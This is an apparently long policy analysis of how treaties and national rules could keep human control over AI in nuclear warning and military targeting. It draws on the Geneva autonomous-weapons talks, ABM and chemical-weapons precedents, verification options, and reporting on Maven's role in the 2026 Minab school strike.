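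Errors enter earlier, when software filters the sensor data and people try to make sense of it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* recounts a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that AI which merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information shaping leaders' view of a crisis. A merged picture can look more certain than any of its inputs. RSIS adds that developers have little data to train or test such systems on. There have been many missile tests and a few false alarms, but never a nuclear missile attack.

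These arguments are persuasive about where errors arise, but they are weaker support for any particular wording, because a person at each step doesn't guarantee a good check. The narrow promise still has some value. If a government came to fear that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, it might become less reluctant to delegate, and a public promise would then make delegation harder to justify.

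### The case for a narrow promise

Opponents of wider coverage argue that it could keep out useful software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives the example of early-warning AI that leaves leaders more time by processing satellite, radar and other signals faster. It also warns that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could set off an arms race. The same ability to interpret sensor data can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether it is used for early warning or to follow another country's submarines.

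None of the texts above bans AI, and the argument about false alarms is strong only against a ban. The 2022 promise requires a person to stay involved, and a filter like Northrop Grumman's could run under it if an operator could see the tracks it rejected and restore one. The main drawback is the time this check would take. If it takes two minutes out of ten, someone has to decide whether catching the software's errors is worth the delay, and neither side has published timings that would settle the question.

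A more practical argument is that only the narrow promise can win agreement. China accepted human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but abstained when the Assembly asked for control over whole systems. Russia voted against that request. A leader can also state publicly that a human will give the order, whereas inspectors would need access to a country's most secret computers to see whether its officers really check warnings.

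The UN vote supports this argument less than it seems to. The nuclear powers objected to the forum and to the resolution's lack of balance, and their published reasons don't show that any of them rejected human control over warning or assessment. Three of them had already promised human control over "critical" actions. The vote suggests that a wider promise would have to acknowledge AI's benefits and be negotiated among the nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association reports no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

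Some proposals are meant to make progress without settling the wording. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and for military officials to report regularly on the AI-assisted tools they use in nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its own safeguards with AI in mind. A country could benefit from such a review even if it kept it secret, because it could find a dangerous filter in its own warning system.

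## Do proposed rules on autonomous weapons cover targeting software?

Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade on rules for conventional weapons that choose their own targets. These rules are detailed, while governments' promises about nuclear weapons are mostly one sentence long. In September 2026, the diplomats agreed on a description that covers weapons able to find, choose and attack a target by themselves, but leaves out most software that recommends targets to a person.

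### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, such as a 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023, they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and kept revising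 a single "rolling text". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

### Identify, select and engage

Under paragraph 25 of that report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technical components "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

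Under the Geneva text, a system must be able to identify, select and engage targets. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon can select and engage them. "Identify" had dropped out of the Geneva text at one stage, and the chair restored it for the 2026 sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The added word narrows the definition because a system must do more to count, and software that only recognises targets remains outside it. A weapon that chooses among tanks a person has already identified would meet the directive's definition but arguably not the Geneva one.

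The functions don't have to be in one machine. A camera on a drone, a program on a server and a missile on a truck could together make up an autonomous weapon system. It is less clear how closely they have to be linked. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* required a "functionally integrated combination". On EJIL: Talk!'s reading, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside the definition, because the battery can fire without the data.

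The adopted phrase, "operating together", looks looser. The chair said it meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! casts doubt on that. In a modern network, the sensor that spots a target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that fires may differ from one attack to the next. Read literally, the phrase could make software part of a weapon simply because it may feed a targeting process that includes a weapon. The software might then need a legal review under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

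The chair also told the group that a system's capability matters, not its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on what a system was designed for. Under the US directive, by contrast, intended use is a factor in classifying semi-autonomous weapons. Under paragraph 25, a drone that can carry out a whole attack alone has the relevant capability even if it is ordered to wait for an operator.

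The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news account of the adopted texts.

### Fifty nominations under the Geneva text

In the case of the officer who approves 50 targets with one click, the program that nominated them can't attack anything, so by itself it is not an autonomous weapon system. The program and the missiles together might be one if the software can send coordinates to the launcher and fire. If missile crews have to type in the coordinates, the combination can't engage a target without an operator, and paragraph 25 doesn't apply.

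If the link is automatic and the commander could turn off the setting that requires the officer's click, the combination has the capability and is covered unless the exception applies. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people behind the attack "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified. A category of targets from which the system picks does not count. An officer who approves every rocket launcher the software finds in a valley has approved a category, so the system is covered. The directive also covers it.

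A closed list of 50 is harder to classify. It isn't a category, because each entry is fixed when the officer approves it. But the officer didn't identify any of the entries, and "themselves determined" suggests more than agreeing with a machine. In practice a government would probably count the approval as enough, since otherwise whether the same equipment met the definition would depend on how carefully somebody read a list. The officer also has to decide when the attack happens, so approving the list but leaving the timing to the software shouldn't meet the exception. All of this relies on the chair's oral explanation, and a government that dislikes it can argue that only the written paragraph counts.

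A target-recommendation tool with a human approver therefore usually falls outside the definition, and so outside the control requirements, which apply only to systems that meet it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted elements call for responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also take measures against biased data and automation bias. It is odd that this last requirement doesn't cover recommendation tools, because their users must regularly decide whether to trust a machine's output.

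The requirements might still apply to the tool indirectly. The December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations relating to an autonomous weapon, in particular the effects of its identifying, selecting and engaging functions. If a commander sends such a weapon into a valley because a separate program recommended it, that assessment rests partly on the program's recommendation. A state that took automation bias seriously would have to examine the program too, but the draft did not explicitly require this.

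Governments also disagree about how much the word "control" requires, even for weapons. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

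The table applies paragraph 25 to the six roles. In the middle column, the software is a separate tool, and a person chooses the target and the timing. In the last column, the software is part of a network that can go from detection to a lethal attack without an operator.

| Role | Covered as a separate tool? | Covered as part of such a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | No | Yes, as part of identifying |
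| Summarising | No | Probably not, if only people read the summary |
| Assessing | No | Yes, as part of identifying or selecting |
| Generating options | No | Only if the network itself chooses among the options |
| Recommending | No | Yes, if the weapon can act on the recommendation |
| Executing | No | Yes |

Whether the rules cover a program can therefore depend on what it is connected to. An army could keep its targeting software outside the definition by leaving one manual step before the launcher, even if that step is only copying numbers from one screen to another.

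### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. According to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed drafting a protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

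Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how members weakened the proposal during the last night of talks. They changed a mandate to negotiate a protocol into one to negotiate "an instrument", but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. they had removed both, and they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, with a recommendation on whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

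For targeting software, what the rules cover matters more than whether they will be binding, which was the focus of press coverage. Members endorsed the September elements, and the new instrument is meant to set out how the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems. Even if it became a binding protocol, it would not cover a separate tool that recommends targets. Members could reopen the definition, since paragraph 25 is without prejudice to future understandings, but any one member could block this.

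Supporters of a treaty may pursue one outside the CCW. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against. A treaty drafted outside the CCW could have a wider scope without either country's consent, but neither would have to join it.

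### Wider texts with softer duties

Several other documents deal with military AI in general, so they cover targeting software. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued on 9 November 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department counts both weapons and decision-support systems as military AI. States that endorse the declaration agree that they should test these systems, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train the people who use or approve them to understand their limits and resist automation bias.

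The declaration, unlike the Geneva text, would cover the officer with 50 nominations. But it is not legally binding, and it would call only for the officer to be trained and for senior officials to oversee the system. It sets no minimum for what the officer must do before clicking.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, have a similarly wide scope. The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which also addressed human control over nuclear weapons. It calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI generally, including human judgment and control over the use of force. Each government can decide how much involvement is "appropriate" for a targeting program, as it can under Directive 3000.09.

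The UN General Assembly has separated decision support from autonomous weapons. Its December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain affirmed that international law applies to these systems throughout their life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. This put decision support on the UN's agenda, but it also gave governments a reason they can cite for keeping it out of the CCW talks. The Assembly's process produces reports and recommendations, and its resolutions don't bind states.

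### The Red Cross, governments and campaigners

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats autonomous weapons and decision support as separate problems. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper for the Review Conference, it complained that the expert group had only confirmed general principles of law, and that the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one. After the conference, it called the outcome a missed opportunity.

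The ICRC holds that decision-support software must not displace a person's legal judgement, which is a milder standard than a ban. The milder standard makes sense if the person can really refuse the software's advice, but it is harder to justify if an officer has 20 seconds per target.

The mandate for the Geneva talks mentions only weapons, so governments that want to keep that scope hardly need to argue for it. The main dispute has been whether even weapons need new rules. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. Türkiye doesn't want the agreed elements to become the basis of a binding instrument. A better argument for a narrow scope is that a definition covering everything that contributes to an attack, even a weather station, would cover most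 of an army's computers, and a government could hardly apply strict duties to all of them.

Campaigners see targeting software as part of the autonomous weapons problem. Løvold reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said after the Review Conference that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". In September the coalition provided a speaker for an event whose title included "Military AI Beyond Weapons", according to the meeting schedule of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The organisers planned to compare the EU AI Act with South Korea's AI law to see how human judgment and control could work in practice.

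The event's title also mentioned a "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control", but the December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners may still accept a narrow text as a start. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the September report doesn't fully reflect the progress in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

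### Extending meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues have the most developed proposal for covering decision support. Meaningful human control began as a demand about autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Article 36 used the term to distinguish real control from perfunctory sign-off. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person can approve every strike and still be giving only perfunctory sign-off. In their view, the human is there partly to catch the machine's mistakes, which a person can't do without enough time and information.

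They build on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which users must be able to assess whether a weapon will attack only lawful targets, and to intervene if needed. With decision support, the main danger is a distorted picture of the situation. Their parallel requirement is that human decision-makers must be in a position to:

- assess whether what the software has perceived is true;
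- form a considered and well-informed judgment about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

To make this possible, the proposal calls for interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag situations where they are likely to rely too much on the software. Commanders would have to define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training would teach people to question the software as well as operate it. The proposal also takes into account that officers have a career incentive to agree with the software even when they have doubts. An officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will probably get the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI.

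Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty on military AI, with national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. They also think existing international law can be read as requiring this kind of control. Türkiye might not accept that reading, since it has rejected the idea that "control" adds anything to existing law, even for autonomous weapons.

An officer who approves 50 targets with one click would violate this requirement, because nobody can form a considered judgment about 50 targets in that time. The requirement would apply whether the software was connected to a launcher or a clerk typed in the coordinates, which would remove the easy way around paragraph 25. It is weaker on omissions, because an officer can question a label on a building but will have trouble questioning a report that the software filtered out, unless the system also shows what it discarded.

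The requirement sets no clear threshold. Twenty seconds spent checking that a target is male clearly fails, and an hour with the original video and an independent source probably passes, but an inspector could not tell from the text whether five minutes is enough. Two armies could use the same program in very different ways and both claim to comply.

Amoroso and colleagues could answer that the law of armed conflict already relies on standards like this. Their requirement also concerns whether people are *in a position to* judge, so an inspector wouldn't have to determine what anyone was thinking. The inspector could check whether the interface gave access to the source video, how many targets each officer had to handle per shift, and whether the officer had authority to say no. These checks make the standard more testable than it first appears, though somebody would still have to set the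 numerical limits.

Nuclear warning is a harder case because an officer may have too little time to verify an AI system's report of a launch. If the officer must be able to verify it, a strict reading would then rule out AI detection altogether. Amoroso and colleagues don't propose such a ban. A government that wanted to keep its detector could adopt a looser reading that required only a good interface and a trained operator.

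## How did older arms-control treaties limit upstream equipment?

A radar that warns of a missile attack can also guide missile-defence interceptors, and a chemical used to make ink can also be used to make mustard gas. Negotiators who wanted to ban missile defences or mustard gas therefore had to decide how far upstream the ban should go. They set physical limits on the radars and restricted the chemicals both by purpose and by list. A later ban on blinding lasers depended on what a weapon's designers intended.

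### Radars that could serve a banned defence

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each side could keep two sites with 100 interceptors each, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site.

Early-warning radars were hard to limit because both governments needed them to detect an attack, but a large radar that tracks incoming warheads can also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, but a country that already had them in the right places could have added the interceptors fairly quickly.

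Article VI therefore allowed each party to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border, facing out, detects approaching warheads but covers little of the country behind it, where a defence would have to track them.

The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which accompanied the treaty, set a second limit, on the power and size of phased-array radars. These radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. A radar's average emitted power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. A radar with 20,000 watts and 100 square metres has a product of two million and is allowed. Doubling the antenna area raises the product to four million, which is over the limit. Power and antenna area both help a radar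 search the sky, so a designer could not escape the limit by trading one for the other.

Older arms-control treaties limited upstream equipment through physical proxies, restricting something visible or measurable that tends to go with the banned use. But the ceiling on radars had exceptions, including one for radars that track objects in space, which depended on the radar's purpose.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

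In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Work had begun several years earlier, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery. The site was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border, and the antenna faced northeast across Soviet territory.

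Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space. American officials replied that it was tilted towards the horizon, closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. The Soviet paper *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty* made a countercharge about a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland, which is not on the periphery of the United States. The Americans said they were only modernising an old station. The treaty expressly permits modernising ABM systems but doesn't mention modernising early-warning radars.

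By December 1986 a Soviet arms-control official had privately conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. American instructions for the treaty's third five-year review, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, still listed dismantling the radar as a main objective. Arms Control Wonk (2019) recounts that in September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. The next month he publicly called it an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Evidence that dismantling had begun appeared only in May 1990, according to *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

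The radar was probably never meant to run a missile defence, although the Los Angeles Times had described it as a potential "battle manager". It was designed to operate at a low frequency, which makes tracking imprecise and leaves a radar easily blinded by nuclear explosions. American members of Congress and experts who visited in 1987 found ordinary windows and no protection against blast. So the location rule caught a radar that would have done little for a banned defence, as rules based on a proxy usually do. But the rule also gave the Americans a violation they could photograph, and the Soviets had to rely on the exception for space tracking to defend the radar. The dispute lasted six years and might have been much shorter without that exception.

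### An adjunct or a substitute?

The ABM Treaty's negotiators knew that another device might one day do a radar's job. In the agreed statements, they said that future components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars would be subject to discussion and specific limits. They also understood that the treaty did not limit an "adjunct", a device that only helped a radar.

The distinction was disputed in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began work on a nationwide missile shield. One project, the Airborne Optical Adjunct, put a heat-sensing telescope on a Boeing 767 to track warheads. The treaty banned developing and testing airborne ABM components, so the aircraft was legal only if it could not replace a radar. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the tests, arguing that adjuncts are not components. Critics pointed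 to early programme descriptions, in which the telescope would find targets, distinguish warheads from decoys and hand over tracking to a ground radar. A large radar had done much the same work in an earlier American defence.

In 1988 the SDI office told Congress that the aircraft's telescope could not continuously track an uncooperative target. A year later it said an upgrade would add that ability. The upgrade could therefore turn the aircraft from an adjunct into a substitute without changing how it looked from outside.

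A planned early-warning satellite raised a problem even closer to the one AI poses. SDI officials argued that the first model would be legal because its onboard computers and communications were too weak to direct interceptors, but no Soviet satellite could have checked this.

In the AI debate, the term "decision support" plays the role that "adjunct" played then. Applied to AI, the old test would be whether the software could replace the officer it helps. If a program produces a list of targets with coordinates and the officer only clicks to approve it, the program could replace the officer's assessment, even though a human formally decides. A tool that finds last week's reports could not replace that assessment. The drawback of this test is that almost any program that estimates the probability of attack could substitute for an analyst, including one that a careful analyst uses only as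 a second opinion.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty also classified equipment by how it was tested. Article VI barred both sides from testing non-ABM missiles and radars "in an ABM mode". The United States said in 1972 that this would include, for example, a radar taking measurements during an ABM interceptor test at the same range. When American intelligence saw a Soviet air-defence radar operating during such tests in 1973 and 1974, the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's private forum for ambiguous cases. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of "in an ABM mode".

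Later agreements between the United States and Russia added numerical limits. They barred tests of shorter-range defences against targets with ranges above 3,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. But each country still had to judge for itself whether systems with faster interceptors complied. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

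### Chemicals with an honest use

A rule based on location would not work for chemicals, because factories all over the world make and ship them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, instead defines chemical weapons by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

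The last condition makes the definition enforceable. Even without knowing a small ink factory's intentions, an inspector can find that it has bought fifty times more of a mustard-gas precursor than it needs to make ink.

The convention adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit.

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Example | Main quantity limit or threshold |
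|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no civilian use | Sarin | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for permitted purposes |
| 2 | Significant precursors and some toxic chemicals, with modest civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for mustard gas | For most precursors, a site must be declared above one tonne a year |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | A site must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year |

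The definition and the schedules each cover gaps in the other. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because water companies and industry use so much of it, but a bomb filled with chlorine is still a chemical weapon under the definition. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The purpose-based definition already covered them, and member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

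### Lasers and what their designers meant

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It does not ban the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes, and it does not cover blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate use.

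A ban on lasers designed to blind people is narrow enough for armies to accept. It also lets a government keep a laser that blinds people, as long as it can plausibly say that the laser was designed for something else. The protocol has no inspectors to check design documents.

### What carries over to software

Software has no direct equivalent of a radar's location or antenna size. A government can copy a model to another building in minutes, and an update can turn a search tool overnight into one that recommends targets. Under the radar limits, a rival would also have seen years of construction before a defence was ready, but a ban on an AI role would not provide that warning.

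A treaty could still use some physical proxies if it regulated the software's surroundings. It could forbid any data link between an AI system and the equipment that composes launch orders, or require a staffed desk between the warning computers and the president's conference. Inspectors could check for the desk and, with more difficulty, for cables. These rules would not catch an AI summary that an officer reads aloud over the phone, just as a border radar's location doesn't show who receives its data.

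A test based on design intent works for software built for one job, such as a program that marks people as suspected militants. It works poorly for general-purpose language models, which may assess a nuclear attack if an officer pastes in the sensor readings, even though their makers did not design them specifically for that.

Combining a purpose test with lists looks like the best starting point. A drafter could list AI roles the way the chemical schedules list substances, with strict limits on recommending a strike and only a declaration required for translation. The EU AI Act does something similar for civilian software. Chemical limits can be set in tonnes, but AI has no good equivalent, since one copy of a model can do the work of a thousand. Limits might instead depend on throughput, such as the number of targets a system nominates each day or the share of reports it discards, or on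 what the system is connected to. A "document search" tool with a live feed from early-warning satellites is as suspicious as an ink factory with more chemical-weapons precursor than it needs to make ink.

The ABM Treaty's rule on testing may be even more useful. A treaty could count a model as an assessment system if a military has tested or exercised it to assess attacks, whatever its name or original purpose. This would avoid arguments about intent. But unlike missile tests, which take place in the open, software tests can be run on a laptop, so checking compliance would require access to the test records.

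Updates to an AI system would revive the Thule argument, with one side calling a new version routine modernisation and the other calling it a new system. A rule would have to define which changes require a fresh classification, perhaps any new role, data source or recipient.

### How anyone could check

If a rule requires an officer to assess the sensor readings before seeing an AI system's estimate, timed logs of both steps are the obvious evidence of compliance. Logs that also record who saw each output and which version of the model was running would show an overnight update. Filters would have to log what they discard, because otherwise the record would contain only the alerts that got through.

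Logs can be forged, but a cryptographic hash can reveal later changes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A government could give another party the hash of each day's log while keeping the log secret. In a dispute, it could produce the log and show that nobody had changed it since sharing the hash. The hash would not prove that the log was complete or truthful in the first place, and no log shows how carefully the officer looked.

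Inspectors could also examine procedures by reading checklists and duty rosters, asking officers what they do when they disagree with the software, and checking whether anyone has the authority to stop a warning from going further. Staffing and training change more slowly than code, so the findings would stay current longer than those from a code inspection. But inspectors would learn how the work is supposed to be done, which may differ from what officers do on a night shift.

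Exercises would directly test how much warning staff depend on an AI system. Organisers could give the staff a false warning that the system rates as near certain and see whether anyone catches it, or switch the system off and see whether the staff can still do the job. European states have invited foreign observers to large military exercises since the 1980s, though those observers watch troops and tanks. In a warning centre, the crew would know it was being watched, and the host could install a more restrained version of the software for the day.

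National certification would let a country report on its own systems without admitting foreign inspectors. Directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories already assess the stockpile every year, and the president passes their reports to Congress. A similar certificate could list each AI system in the nuclear chain, its role, any changes since the previous year and the official who vouched for it. Legislators with security clearances could call that official to testify. The government would still be assessing itself, but a named official has more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous programme office does.

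Between states, declarations are the easiest step. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, proposes that nuclear-armed states publish their strategies for using AI in nuclear forces, possibly with backing from the UN Security Council. It also suggests hotlines for incidents involving AI. But Su and colleagues stress that each country has its own understanding of "human control", so two governments could make the same declaration and run very different systems. A declaration would be more useful if it named functions, for example by stating which of the six roles AI fills in missile warning and who checks the result.

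Su and colleagues consider blanket bans on capabilities unlikely because states want the advantage those capabilities offer. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. That agreement let both navies keep their ships but limited what the crews did with them. A rule that an officer must look first would also restrict behaviour rather than capabilities.

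### The secrecy objection

Governments have good reasons to keep inspectors away from these systems. If a rival learned what a warning filter discards, it could try to build a missile that the filter would ignore. If it learned how long the human check takes, it could plan an attack around the delay. Logs from a real crisis might also reveal which sensors work. This objection is stronger than the usual reluctance to share secrets, because transparency could make the warning system itself less reliable.

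It applies much more to code and thresholds than to procedures. India has published the outline of its nuclear command, in which only a political council can authorise use and an executive council advises. The United States has described who nominates, vets and approves nuclear targets. A statement that an officer assesses every warning before it goes further would reveal little more than these descriptions do.

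The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for sensitive sites called managed access. The host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers while inspectors are in the room. This works for chemicals because inspectors can test a sample from a pipe without seeing what is on the computers. For AI, the evidence is on the computers, so managed access could work for an inspection of staffing and procedures but would hide most of what matters about the software.

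Another reply is to leave the most sensitive checks to cleared national inspectors. This almost completely answers the secrecy objection, and the inspectors could find a dangerous filter before an enemy finds it or an accident reveals it. It does much less to reassure a rival, who would see at most a certificate.

Governments sometimes open secret sites when they want an agreement badly enough. The Soviet Union let the American team into the radar building at Krasnoyarsk, although the treaty didn't require it. But that building was empty, and a working warning centre would be far harder to show.

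None of the replies deals with hidden copies of software. Satellites could search the whole Soviet Union for large radars, but they still missed one for years. An inspector in a warning centre could confirm that the software works as declared, but could not rule out another program running next door. Inspection can therefore help enforce a rule that a person must do a particular job, since inspectors can watch people doing it, but it can do very little to enforce a rule that AI must be absent.

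## How much does AI advice change what people decide?

Rules that reserve a decision for a person depend on that person noticing when the software is wrong. Reporters have reconstructed how armies use targeting software, but they can rarely tell what an officer would have decided without it. Experimenters can, because they control the advice and know the right answer. However, their subjects are usually students or doctors at a screen, not people in combat.

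### What Maven did in Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. The Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and matches weapons to targets, handled much of the process between detecting a target and striking it.

Since Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, commanders have been able to ask the software for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command used Maven by March 2026.

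Accounts differ on whether the software picks targets. Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select them independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Part of this disagreement is about the word "select", which is as ambiguous here as in Directive 3000.09.

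The public figures on Maven's accuracy mostly predate its language models and several rounds of upgrades, so they are a poor guide to the 2026 system. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

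No review time per target has been published for the Iran campaign either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check whether a target is legitimate, though this is an informed opinion and not a measurement.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 182.

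The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Amnesty International USA identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile from video, missile fragments, satellite images and interviews. Just Security points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not officially accepted responsibility. In June, President Trump said he didn't think "it was us", according to AP (2026).

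The best-supported cause of the school strike is outdated data. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported a military inquiry's preliminary findings in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates. A fence had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

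People had at least two chances to catch the error. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, writes that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Before the strike, senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The warnings were alerts inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).

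The part AI played is much less certain. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who went further and argued that AI could have prevented it, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. They think the base was on a list the military had compiled over decades. But Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that somebody had added the school to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg had reported by October that Maven recommended the site. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that press reports attribute to US officials. The Pentagon had not released its findings by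 26 November.

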